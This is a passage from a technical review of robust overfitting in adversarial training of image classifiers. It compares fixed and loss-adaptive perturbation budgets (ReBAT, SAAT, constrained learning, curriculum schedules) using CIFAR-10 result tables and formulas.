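A larger budget reduces overfitting. At 10/255 and 12/255 it also improves the best robust accuracy by about a point. The attack is too strong at 16/255, where the best AutoAttack accuracy falls slightly below the baseline and natural accuracy is 14 points lower. The number of attack steps also rose from 10 to 20 at the larger budgets, so ε was not the only change.

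The bottom rows are the strongest evidence that a fixed budget is not enough to cause robust overfitting. With ε fixed at 8/255, a gentler drop in the learning rate almost eliminates the decline. It shrinks the decline more than any of the larger budgets does, and it reduces natural accuracy much less than budgets of 12/255 or above.

### Overfitting peaks near 10/255

Wang and colleagues also compared budgets from 0 to 20/255, each used for the whole of training. Overfitting grew with the budget up to about 10/255 and then shrank. Yu and colleagues stopped at 10/255, so they could have seen only the increase.

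The decline at larger budgets fits both theories. A very large budget should reduce overfitting if easy attacked images cause it, because few images ever become easy, and also if memorised non-robust features cause it, because the network can't memorise them.

Later results also suggest that the decline is partly a matter of how one measures it. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, report robust accuracy for three training budgets on CIFAR-10:

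| Training budget | Best (%) | Last (%) | Fall (points) | Fall as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8 | 42.5 | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 38.7 | 34.1 | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 3.2 | 10% |

The low accuracies at 12/255 and 16/255 suggest that each network was tested at the budget it was trained with. As the budget grows, overfitting shrinks in percentage points but hardly changes as a share of the best accuracy, because the best accuracy is also lower. Differences in best accuracy don't explain Wang and colleagues' results in the previous table, where every network was tested at 8/255 and had a similar best accuracy.

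### ReBAT and ReBAT++

Wang and colleagues used their findings to design ReBalanced Adversarial Training (ReBAT). It lowers the learning rate only slightly and adds a loss term that keeps the network's predictions close to those of its weight-averaged copy. ReBAT++ also raises the training budget to 10/255 after the learning rate drops.

| Network and method | Natural, last (%) | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) |
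|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18, standard | 84.67 | 47.51 | 42.31 |
| PreAct ResNet-18, ReBAT | 81.91 | 51.13 | 51.22 |
| PreAct ResNet-18, ReBAT++ | 78.85 | 51.49 | 51.39 |
| WideResNet-34-10, standard | 87.04 | 51.94 | 45.87 |
| WideResNet-34-10, ReBAT | 85.52 | 54.78 | 54.80 |
| WideResNet-34-10, ReBAT++ | 81.59 | 54.80 | 54.91 |

ReBAT removes the overfitting while keeping the budget fixed. The larger budget in ReBAT++ adds less than 0.4 points of robust accuracy and lowers natural accuracy by 3 to 4 points, which is a poor tradeoff for most purposes. ReBAT also adds little training time. In Wang and colleagues' timings, a ReBAT epoch took 136 seconds, compared with 132 for standard adversarial training and 353 for MLCAT with weight perturbation.

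### Wrong labels and hard images

Other researchers blame the labels. A training label normally assigns all the probability to one class, and *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes robust overfitting to excessive memorisation of such labels. It proposes temporal ensembling, which averages the network's predictions for each image over past epochs and penalises new predictions that are far from that average. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) explains that the penalty takes effect around the first drop in the learning rate and stops the network from becoming confident about images with a high loss. In Wang and colleagues' tests, temporal ensembling cut the late fall in PreAct ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy from 5.2 points to 1.0.

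*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) explains why these labels could be harmful. An attack changes the image but keeps the original label, even though the altered image's true class probabilities may be different. If so, the model is fitting a slightly wrong label.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) showed that training networks on deliberately mislabelled images made them much easier to attack, while their error on clean images grew far more slowly. Stopping training early avoided much of the harm. This pattern resembles robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls while accuracy on clean images holds up.

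Wang and colleagues object that memorising wrong labels can't explain why adversarial training overfits but ordinary training hardly does. The objection is weaker if the attack itself makes the labels wrong, because ordinary training has no attack.

The conflict with Yu and colleagues is harder to resolve. If memorising high-loss images harms robustness, removing those images should help, but in their experiments it didn't.

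### Recent explanations

Research in 2025 and 2026 has increasingly examined what the network memorises or forgets. Wei and colleagues focus on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help to rule out frogs and cats, but they also make a car look a little like a truck. Once the network's loss is low, it can reduce the loss further by ignoring wheels and relying on features unique to cars. It then has less evidence when an attack hides those unique features.

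They measured how much the evidence for different classes overlapped. With a budget of 8/255, their score rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the best checkpoint, then fell to 9.0 by the end. At 16/255 it peaked at only 17.5, so the network had fewer shared features to forget. At 2/255 the best and last checkpoints differed little. This fits the pattern of overfitting first rising and then declining as the budget grows. But the evidence is mostly a correlation between the score and robust accuracy, and a network that was memorising images for another reason might also lose shared features.

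In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 ResNet-18 and 60 WideResNet-34-10 networks on CIFAR-10, using six training methods. Among the 50,000 training images, they found 5,217 that every ResNet-18 got wrong at its most robust epoch, and 1,559 that every WideResNet-34-10 did. They call these hard images robustly unlearnable for that design. The network can't find a robust feature that explains the label, so it eventually memorises noise in the image instead.

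To test this, they made training sets in which up to 20% of the images were unlearnable. ResNet-18 overfitted more as that share grew. They also proved a version of the claim for a simple two-layer network, whose robust test error goes to almost zero when all the images are learnable. If a few are unlearnable, the network memorises noise and its robust error ends up at least about one half.

Changing the labels can prevent this too. In adversarial distillation, a network learns from the class probabilities of another robust network, the teacher. Lee and Chung compared a teacher that was confident about the unlearnable images with one that was unsure, using five versions of distillation. The average late fall in robust accuracy was 7.23 points with the confident teacher and 0.53 with the unsure one.

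The size of the unlearnable set can't fully explain the late fall in robustness, though. The set is 70% smaller for WideResNet-34-10 than for ResNet-18, yet in Wang and colleagues' tests the larger network lost slightly more AutoAttack accuracy late in training (6.1 points against 5.2). Perhaps a large network has fewer images to memorise but memorises them more thoroughly.

Researchers haven't settled on one cause. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites work that attributes robust overfitting to particular subsets of examples, training stability and the complexity of what the network has to represent. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that a newer rule for updating the weights speeds up early progress, but training still ends in overfitting. Like Rice and colleagues in 2020, it recommends stopping when robust accuracy on validation images peaks.

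### Predictions that separate the accounts

Some of these theories may describe different stages of one process. A lower learning rate lets the network memorise hard images, which reduces their loss. That would explain why the images that became easy after the rate dropped did most of the harm in Yu and colleagues' experiments, but not why removing high-loss images at epoch 100 didn't help. Removing images by loss range may have left many of the unlearnable ones in the training set.

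Training for longer should distinguish the label-noise theory from the others. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* describes robust overfitting as the early part of a double descent, in which test error rises and later falls again. If so, robust accuracy should recover with enough training, which none of the other theories predicts.

In Lee and Chung's mathematical model, the time needed to memorise noise is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a high rate should bring overfitting sooner. However, Wang and colleagues found no overfitting at a constant high rate of 0.1. The model leaves out the randomness of training on small batches, which may stop a real network from memorising noise at that rate.

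Lee and Chung found that ResNet-18 overfitted more as they replaced learnable images with unlearnable ones. We would expect the opposite if a fixed budget caused robustness to fall late in training. The network can learn every image in a training set with no unlearnable ones, so attacks at 8/255 should weaken soonest there and overfitting should be worst.

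## How can an attack be set by the loss it causes, and does that help?

Choosing budgets differently might still produce better networks, even if a fixed budget isn't what makes robustness fall late in training. In *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (SAAT), Yu and colleagues alter each training image a little more at a time until the network's loss on it reaches at least a chosen value, ρ. A more robust network needs larger changes to reach that loss, so the budget grows as the network becomes more robust during training. The budget also differs from image to image.

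The figures below come from the 2022 preprint. *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* published a later version by Yu and colleagues online in April 2026. Its abstract contains the same argument against fixed budgets and no new figures.

### The objective and the search

A standard attack looks for the highest loss within its budget. SAAT looks for the lowest loss that is at least ρ:

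$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)\ge\rho$$

The attack therefore aims for a loss of ρ and no more. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, as usual.

The budget ε doesn't appear in this formula, and nothing in the formula favours small changes. If a tiny change and a huge one both give a loss of exactly ρ, they are equally good solutions. The preference for small changes comes from the way Yu and colleagues search for a solution:

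1. Compute the loss on the unaltered image. If it is already at least ρ, leave the image alone.
2. Otherwise, raise ε from 0 to τ, which is 2/255 in their experiments.
3. Take up to K = 3 PGD steps within this budget, each of size 2/255, and stop as soon as the loss reaches ρ.
4. If the loss is still below ρ, raise ε by another τ and carry on from the altered image.
5. Give up once ε reaches a cap, ε_max, and train on the image as it then stands.

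The cap is necessary because the loss on some images never reaches ρ. Yu and colleagues found a few images whose loss stayed below ρ even with a budget of 255/255, which lets the attack change any pixel to any colour.

The search and the formula give different results for images that the network already gets badly wrong. If an unaltered image has a loss of 3 and ρ is 1.5, the formula produces a change meant to lower its loss to 1.5, which makes the image easier. The search leaves the image unchanged, which is more sensible. The search also tends to overshoot ρ slightly, because it stops at the first loss above ρ.

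Anyone reimplementing the method will need to decide how to handle odd caps, which the loop as printed can exceed. With ε_max = 9/255 and increases of 2/255, for example, ε would go from 8/255 to 10/255. Yu and colleagues report different results for caps of 9/255 and 10/255, so their code presumably trims the last increase.

### A worked example

Suppose that two networks each have a loss of 0.1 on an unaltered image, and that the loss rises linearly with ε. The numbers are invented, and real loss curves bend.

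| | Less robust network | More robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the unaltered image | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rise in loss per 1/255 of budget | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Budget that gives a loss of 1.5 | 4/255 | 14/255 |
| Loss at a fixed budget of 8/255 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

With ρ = 1.5, the attack has to raise the loss by 1.4. That takes 1.4 ÷ 0.35 = 4 units of budget for the first network and 1.4 ÷ 0.10 = 14 for the second. A fixed budget of 8/255 raises the first network's loss to 2.9, so the network gives the correct class a probability of only 0.06 and its answer is certainly wrong. With the same budget, the second network gives the correct class a probability of 0.41, and its answer may well be right.

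The two columns could also describe one network early and late in training, or on two images. In each case SAAT brings the loss to about 1.5, while the loss under a fixed budget depends on the state of the network and the image.

As a network becomes more robust under a fixed budget, its adversarial loss falls. Under SAAT, the loss stays near ρ and the budget grows instead, until the attack reaches its cap. SAAT's attack also keeps the network from fitting its training images very closely, just as leaving out easy images does, so less overfitting under SAAT doesn't show that weak attacks cause overfitting.

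### From natural training to standard adversarial training

If ρ is 0 or below, SAAT is the same as ordinary training. Cross-entropy is never negative, so every image passes the first check and the attack never starts.

If ρ is extremely large, no image's loss reaches it, and every attack continues until its budget reaches the cap, ε_max. SAAT then amounts to standard adversarial training at ε_max, except that it widens the budget gradually instead of allowing all of it from the first step.

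Intermediate values of ρ give a mixture of unaltered and attacked images that changes during training. An untrained ten-class network gives every class roughly the same probability, so its loss is about 2.30 on almost every image. With ρ = 1.5, the full algorithm therefore begins by training on unaltered images. Attacks start once training brings some losses below 1.5.

### What the search costs

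When ε is capped at 14/255, it can take seven values (2/255, 4/255 and so on up to 14/255). With three PGD steps at each value, an attack may need 21 gradient steps, compared with 10 in ordinary PGD training. Updating the weights takes one more gradient computation in both cases, so a training iteration can take 22 gradient computations instead of 11.

Many attacks stop earlier. In the worked example, the first step at each new value of ε moves the image to the edge of its new budget. The loss reaches 1.5 at the fourth step for the less robust network and at the nineteenth for the more robust one.

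The time this saves depends on the code. A graphics processor runs the attack on a whole batch of images at once, so the batch takes as long as its slowest image unless the program removes the finished ones. A batch of 128 probably contains some images that never reach ρ, and these use every step. The amount of computation also grows with the cap. Some experiments by Yu and colleagues use ε_max = 128/255, which allows up to 64 values of ε and 192 gradient steps.

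Yu and colleagues say the best way to estimate the right budget is an open question. They acknowledge that starting from zero slows training, but they don't report training times. For scale, *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports 12,615 seconds, or about 3.5 hours, for 200 epochs of standard adversarial training with ResNet-18 on one data-centre GPU. Doubling the work would increase that to about 7 hours.

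### Results on PreAct ResNet-18

SAAT attacks easy targets, which are images whose loss reaches 1.5 before the budget reaches 8/255, less strongly than standard training does. It attacks hard targets, whose loss is still below 1.5 at 8/255, more strongly if the cap allows it.

Yu and colleagues tested the two changes separately on CIFAR-10. They kept the cap at 8/255 when weakening attacks on easy targets, and raised it, sometimes along with ρ, when strengthening attacks on hard targets. All tests used a budget of 8/255, and the results are averages over three runs.

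| Training attack | Natural, best (%) | PGD, best (%) | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, fixed 8/255 | 82.02 | 52.59 | 48.23 | 42.88 |
| Weaker on easy targets, cap 8/255, ρ = 1.5 | 82.97 | 52.87 | 45.54 | 42.77 |
| Stronger on hard targets, cap 10/255, ρ = 1.5 | 80.81 | 53.63 | 47.83 | 44.67 |
| Stronger on hard targets, cap 14/255, ρ = 1.5 | 76.80 | 55.59 | 48.61 | 46.46 |
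| Stronger on hard targets, cap 14/255, ρ = 1.7 | 76.37 | 56.31 | 48.86 | 47.17 |
| Stronger on hard targets, cap 20/255, ρ = 1.5 | 71.89 | 56.11 | 45.96 | 44.94 |

Weakening the attacks on easy targets raises natural accuracy by about 1 point but lowers AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint by 2.7 points. The drop makes sense because an attacker at test time can use the whole 8/255. If an image reaches a loss of 1.5 at 3/255 during training, the network isn't trained on larger perturbations of that image. A loss of 1.5 also doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, so some attacks stop before the network misclassifies the image.

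Strengthening the attacks on hard targets works better. The most robust setting in the table, with a cap of 14/255 and ρ = 1.7, gains 0.63 points of AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint and loses 5.65 points of natural accuracy. The gain in robustness grows to 4.29 points at the end of training, because robustness falls by 1.69 points after its peak instead of 5.35.

The April 2026 abstract describes the improvement over standard adversarial training as substantial. The preprint's figures support that description for networks taken from the end of training, but not for the best checkpoints. The best checkpoint of a standard run, which takes almost no extra work to save, has 82.02% natural and 48.23% AutoAttack accuracy, both higher than those of SAAT's final network (76.38% and 47.17%).

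The gain at the best checkpoint is small but probably real. AutoAttack accuracy varied by less than 0.15 points between runs, and neighbouring settings (ρ = 1.6 and ρ = 1.8) gave almost the same result as ρ = 1.7. But getting the gain requires tuning, since only 8 of the 19 settings that strengthen attacks on hard targets beat the standard network's best checkpoint under AutoAttack.

Yu and colleagues separate the two changes, so the stronger variant presumably leaves easy targets at the usual 8/255. If so, the best results come from using only one of the changes, and the other makes the network less robust.

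### PGD makes the gains look larger

Under PGD, the best SAAT setting improves accuracy over standard training by 3.72 points, almost six times its gain under AutoAttack. PGD accuracy is higher than AutoAttack accuracy by 4.4 points for the standard network, 7.5 points at the best SAAT setting, and more than 10 points at a cap of 20/255.

Part of the reason may be that SAAT measures strength by cross-entropy, which depends on a network's confidence as well as its answers. If a ten-class network scores the correct class 2 points above nine equal rivals, that class has a probability of 0.45 and the loss is 0.80. Halving all the scores lowers the probability to 0.23 and raises the loss to 1.46. The network with halved scores is nearly at ρ = 1.5 without any attack, even though it chooses the same class as the original network for every image.

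A network trained on images with a loss near 1.5 is likely to make low-confidence predictions. When many wrong classes have similar probabilities, a cross-entropy attack tends to raise the scores of all of them. AutoAttack includes attacks that target one wrong class at a time, and raising a single class's score above the correct one's is enough to change the prediction. This explanation fits the widening gap, but nobody seems to have tested it on SAAT.

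### Combining SAAT with weight perturbation

Yu and colleagues also added SAAT to adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which already prevents most of the late fall in robustness.

| Training attack, all with AWP | Natural, best (%) | PGD, best (%) | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 8/255 | 81.47 | 55.54 | 49.96 | 49.28 |
| Weaker on easy targets, cap 8/255, ρ = 1.5 | 83.74 | 56.97 | 48.38 | 46.99 |
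| Stronger on hard targets, cap 9/255, ρ = 1.7 | 79.49 | 56.25 | 50.67 | 49.29 |
| Stronger on hard targets, cap 12/255, ρ = 1.5 | 76.00 | 56.76 | 49.43 | 48.22 |

AWP with a fixed budget does better than every version of SAAT without AWP, at least under AutoAttack. Adding SAAT to AWP raises AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.71 points at the best checkpoint and lowers natural accuracy by about 2 points. At the last checkpoint, the gain is only 0.01 points. SAAT greatly improves the last checkpoint of ordinary training, but this benefit disappears once another method has dealt with overfitting.

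The best cap also drops from 14/255 to 9/255, only 1/255 above the standard budget. Larger caps lower both natural and AutoAttack accuracy but keep raising PGD accuracy. Weaker attacks on easy targets also raise PGD accuracy while lowering AutoAttack accuracy by 1.6 points, so anyone choosing networks by PGD accuracy alone would choose the wrong ones in both cases.

### Why training fails when ρ is above 2.2

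To study ρ by itself, Yu and colleagues set the cap to 128/255 and tried values of ρ from 0 to 2.2. The gap between natural and robust accuracy shrank steadily as ρ rose and had almost vanished at 2.2. Training failed above 2.2. They suggest this might be because robust accuracy should always be lower than natural accuracy, so the gap could not shrink further.

That may describe what happened at 2.2, but it doesn't explain why the limit is there and not at 1.8 or 3. A better explanation is the one that accounts for the collapse of Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks. A network that ignores its input can have a loss of about 2.30 (ln 10) under any attack. If ρ is above 2.30 and the attack can nearly always raise the loss to ρ, the network gets a lower loss by ignoring the image. If ρ is below 2.30, the attack stops at a lower loss, so using the image remains worthwhile.

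The cap also affects how high ρ can be set. A budget of 128/255 is large enough to turn any picture into uniform grey, so the attack can reach almost any target loss. With a cap of 8/255, ρ could be set arbitrarily high, because the method would then become standard adversarial training, which works at that budget.

If this account is right, SAAT should keep working on CIFAR-100 until ρ is near 4.6, because a network that ignores its input has a loss of ln 100, or 4.61, on 100 classes. This would be easy to check. There is a hint of it in the earlier work on raising the loss of easy images, which used a threshold of 4.0 on CIFAR-100, but that isn't a direct test because the method didn't enlarge the budget.

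The tiny gap at ρ = 2.2 therefore does not mean that the network is good. At that loss, the correct class has a probability of only 0.11, barely better than chance.

### One value of ρ for several widths

Part of the case for setting attacks by loss is the idea that one ρ can suit networks of different sizes. Yu and colleagues used ρ = 1.5 and a cap of 128/255 for four WideResNets of different widths, and found that robustness disparity stayed about the same across them.

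The attack adapts to capacity here, as intended. But the method gives all four networks almost the same loss on their attacked training images, so it isn't surprising that their accuracy falls at similar rates. It is less clear whether adapting the attack improves the networks. At the same ρ, raising the cap from 9/255 to 20/255 lowered PreAct ResNet-18's natural accuracy from 81.04% to 71.89%, and the width experiment uses a cap more than six times higher than 20/255.

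Showing that ρ transfers between network sizes better than ε does would require finding the best value of each at every width, judged by accuracy at 8/255. If the best ρ stayed the same across widths while the best ε changed, a trainer could tune ρ on a small network and reuse it on a large one.

### Would a larger fixed budget do the same?

SAAT's best results use budgets of up to 14/255, but Yu and colleagues' main results compare them only with standard training at 8/255. The improvement might therefore come from larger perturbations, not from using the loss to decide which images get them. Yu and colleagues plot accuracy curves for several larger fixed budgets to show that these narrow the gap between natural and robust accuracy, but they don't compare those networks with SAAT under AutoAttack.

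Theory gives some reason to expect a larger fixed budget to help. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation* proves a bound on a network's loss on new data under attacks of size ε, using the training loss at a larger budget, ε + σ. The extra σ allows for the difference between the training images and the wider population of images. Roughly, this implies that the training budget should be somewhat larger than the attacks the network is meant to withstand.

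The missing networks come from two sets of experiments. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) trained ResNet-18 at several fixed budgets and chose the best checkpoint using validation images. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* trained ResNet-18 on the same 200-epoch schedule as Yu and colleagues, and its robust accuracies are typical of those at the end of training. The table compares these networks with SAAT at ρ = 1.5 and a cap equal to the fixed budget. Every test uses a budget of 8/255.

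| Checkpoint | Fixed budget, or SAAT's cap | Fixed: natural (%) | Fixed: AutoAttack (%) | SAAT: natural (%) | SAAT: AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 10/255 | 79.38 | 48.68 | 80.81 | 47.83 |
| Best | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 75.54 | 48.12 |
| Last | 10/255 | 82.32 | 43.17 | 82.14 | 44.67 |
| Last | 12/255 | 79.55 | 44.48 | 79.44 | 45.42 |

The bottom two rows are the best evidence for SAAT. Natural accuracy is almost identical, and SAAT is more robust by 1.5 points at 10/255 and 0.9 points at 12/255. Choosing images by their loss seems to improve robustness when training runs to the end.

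At the best checkpoints, by contrast, SAAT's advantage depends on which fixed budget it is compared with. SAAT does far better than a fixed budget at 16/255, but a fixed budget that large is a poor choice for a test at 8/255 because it lowers both natural and robust accuracy. The fairer comparison is with the best fixed budget, which in these experiments is 10/255, with 79.38% natural accuracy and 48.68% under AutoAttack. SAAT's most robust setting reaches 76.37% and 48.86%, so its robust accuracy is 0.18 points higher and its natural accuracy 3 points lower.

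These comparisons use results from different laboratories, which can differ by more than the effects in question. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *LAS-AT*, trained ResNet-18 at a fixed 15/255 and got 76.7% natural accuracy. That is nearly 12 points above the figure in the table for 16/255, and almost exactly what SAAT gets with a cap of 15/255 (76.62%). If their figure is the right one to compare with, SAAT has no advantage in natural accuracy over a fixed budget. They also found that training at 15/255 rather than 8/255 only slightly improved PGD accuracy at 8/255.

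A much smaller increase in the training budget may be a better trade-off. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) trained WideResNets with budgets of 8/255, 8.8/255 and 9.6/255, and tested them at 8/255 with AutoAttack and another strong attack.

| Training budget | Natural (%) | Robust (%) | Natural, with extra images (%) | Robust, with extra images (%) |
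|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| 8.8/255 | 82.13 | 51.65 | 90.16 | 58.72 |
| 9.6/255 | 83.60 | 51.81 | 89.39 | 58.77 |

Raising the fixed budget to 9.6/255 gained 1.01 points of robust accuracy and lost 1.25 points of natural accuracy. SAAT gained only 0.63 points and lost more than four times as much natural accuracy. However, the natural accuracies are noisy (the figure at 8.8/255 is lower than at 9.6/255), and the network is larger than Yu and colleagues'. With 500,000 extra unlabelled images, the gain shrinks to 0.36 points. Even so, an improvement of this size doesn't require an adaptive attack. Wang and colleagues' single increase to 10/255 late in training also gained about a point.

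A large fixed budget harms AWP. Jia and colleagues trained it at 15/255 and got 66.73% natural and 47.03% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 80.72% and 49.44% at 8/255. This result is little help in judging SAAT, whose best cap with AWP is 9/255. That would require a comparison with AWP at a fixed 9/255, which Yu and colleagues don't include.

A fixed budget can also match SAAT's final networks if the training objective changes. The main method in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation* trains against a set of possible data distributions near the training data and allows for the error from having a limited sample. At a fixed budget of 12/255, its final network has 76.33% natural accuracy and 46.87% AutoAttack accuracy, practically the same as the 76.38% and 47.17% of SAAT's best final network. The fixed-budget method takes only 12.7% longer than standard adversarial training.

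No independent group appears to have published a replication of SAAT, and the preprint's experiments are all on CIFAR-10. A convincing test would train networks with fixed budgets from 8/255 to 14/255, using the same code and schedule, and compare networks with equal natural accuracy. Another useful run would assign SAAT's collection of budgets to images at random. If that run did as well as SAAT, the improvement would not depend on the loss on each image.

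### Putting the limit on the trained network

Another way to use a loss threshold is to apply it to the network instead of the attack. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, keep ε fixed and look for the most robust network whose loss on unaltered images is acceptably low:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\big]\le c$$

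The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over all the images the network might receive, and c is the highest acceptable average loss on clean images. Robey and colleagues call this limit ρ, and training satisfies it by changing the network's weights. SAAT uses the same symbol for the minimum adversarial loss, which the attack reaches by changing the image.

To enforce the ceiling c, they add the clean loss to the training objective with an adjustable weight ν. During training, ν rises in proportion to how far the average clean loss is above c, and falls in the same way when the loss is below c, though never below zero. With an adjustment rate of 0.1 and c = 0.8, for example, a clean loss of 1.3 would raise ν by 0.05, and a clean loss of 0.6 would lower it by 0.02. In their CIFAR-10 run, the clean loss started above the ceiling, so ν grew. The clean loss dropped below the ceiling within several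 epochs, and ν then shrank, which shifted the objective's weight toward attacked images.

The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 for both training and testing.

| Method | Natural (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.8 | 48.1 |
| Ceiling c = 0.5 | 86.0 | 48.4 |
| Ceiling c = 0.8 | 85.0 | 50.1 |
| Ceiling c = 1.0 | 82.1 | 51.7 |
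| Fixed weight ν = 0.1, no ceiling | 86.4 | 49.5 |
| Fixed weight ν = 1.0, no ceiling | 84.5 | 45.8 |

The ceiling controls the trade-off between natural and robust accuracy. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers natural accuracy by 3.9 points and raises robust accuracy by 3.3 points. At c = 0.8, the network beats standard training on both measures with the budget unchanged.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to the ceiling. Robey and colleagues also changed the attack, adding random noise to its steps so that it samples many damaging perturbations instead of moving straight towards one. The two networks trained without a ceiling use the same altered attack, and the one with ν = 0.1 beats the network with c = 0.5 on both measures. At c = 0.8 and c = 1.0, adjusting ν does give higher robust accuracy than any fixed weight they tried. But all of these results use PGD, and SAAT's gain of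 3.72 points under PGD fell to 0.63 under AutoAttack.

Constrained learning has a theoretical advantage. Robey and colleagues prove that solving their training problem yields a network whose average clean loss on new images exceeds c by at most a small amount, which shrinks as the training set grows. They assume, among other things, a sufficiently flexible network and enough data for training losses to predict test losses. SAAT's ρ has no similar guarantee. It describes altered training images and implies no particular accuracy on test images.

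*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the same approach as a way to limit the drop in natural accuracy from adversarial training. One could also swap the two parts of the problem, minimising the clean loss while keeping the adversarial loss at 8/255 below a ceiling. Even with a ceiling of 1.5, this would be nearly the opposite of SAAT with ρ = 1.5. Training would have to improve the network until the average loss under attacks of a fixed size stayed below 1.5, whereas SAAT enlarges the attack each time the loss falls below 1.5.

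## Should the budget start small and grow during training?

SAAT's budget grows because the attack has to keep the loss near ρ. A simpler approach is to start with weak attacks and strengthen them on a schedule. The idea comes from curriculum learning, in which a model learns from easy examples before hard ones. Some schedules add attack steps, some make the attack search its budget more thoroughly, and some raise ε. These schedules are all meant to make early training easier, while the late increase in ReBAT++ is meant to counter overfitting after the learning rate drops.

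### Adding attack steps when validation accuracy stalls

Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, kept ε fixed and increased the number of PGD steps:

1. Train on unaltered images.
2. After each epoch, find the share of validation images that the network gets right under every attack so far, from zero steps up to the current number.
3. If that share hasn't risen for 10 epochs, return to the best weights and add one attack step.
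4. Repeat until the attack has its full number of steps, which is 7 on CIFAR-10.

In a k-step attack each step has size ε/k, so even the one-step attack can use the whole budget of 8/255. The search gets finer during training, but the budget doesn't grow.

The full method has two more parts. Each batch mixes images from weaker and stronger attacks, and the network rounds every colour value to one of 16 levels before classifying a test image. Together these raised ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45.39% to 65.93%, counting an image as correct only if it survived a whole range of attacks. The separate results are less encouraging for the curriculum:

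| Training | Without rounding (%) | With rounding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.39 | 46.27 |
| Curriculum | 41.09 | 62.78 |
| Mixed batches | 38.69 | 39.90 |
| Curriculum and mixed batches | 2.85 | 65.93 |

Without rounding, the curriculum makes the network less robust. Adding mixed batches leaves it with almost no robustness to attacks other than those it trained on, which had up to 7 steps and against which it gets 73.36% right.

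The gain with rounding is doubtful. A rounded value stays the same under most small changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, which can make PGD fail. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work easily broke rounding when it was the only defence. They also tested attacks built on a substitute network, which avoid this problem, but AutoAttack didn't exist yet. Their 65.93% is far above the 48% to 52% that well-tuned standard training later reached under AutoAttack.

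### Scheduling how well the attack has converged

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, object that the number of steps is an unreliable measure of strength, because extra steps can overshoot. They measure how much the attack could still gain within its budget, using a criterion called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC):

$$c(x^k)=\max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\langle x-x^k,\ \nabla_x\ell\big\rangle=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell\|_1-\big\langle x^k-x^0,\ \nabla_x\ell\big\rangle$$

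Here x⁰ is the original image, x^k is the image after k attack steps, and the gradient is the one at x^k. The value c estimates how much further the loss could rise if the gradient stayed the same across the permitted region. A value of zero means that, by this estimate, the attack cannot raise the loss any further.

For example, suppose an image has two colour values and a budget of 8 levels. The attack has moved the values by +8 and +2, and the gradient is +0.03 per level for the first and −0.01 for the second. The first value is already at its limit. Moving the second from +2 to −8 would add 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 to the loss, so c = 0.10. The formula gives the same answer: 8 × 0.04 − (0.24 − 0.02) = 0.10.

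The schedule lowers the acceptable FOSC as training goes on:

$$c_t=\max\Big(c_{\max}-\frac{t}{T'}\,c_{\max},\ 0\Big)$$

On CIFAR-10, c_max is 0.5 and T′ is 100, out of 120 epochs. PGD stops altering an image once its FOSC is no higher than c_t. This limit is 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero from epoch 100, so attacks normally take all 10 steps from then on. The budget stays at 8/255 throughout. Friendly Adversarial Training also cuts attacks short, but it stops them soon after the network misclassifies the image.

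The table compares this schedule with standard training and with Cai and colleagues' curriculum. The C&W attack compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the other classes.

| Network and training | Natural (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) | C&W (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer network, standard | 66.31 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
| 8-layer network, curriculum | 72.40 | 40.12 | 35.77 |
| 8-layer network, FOSC schedule | 72.17 | 42.40 | 37.26 |
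| WideResNet, standard | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| WideResNet, curriculum | 77.43 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| WideResNet, FOSC schedule | 85.03 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

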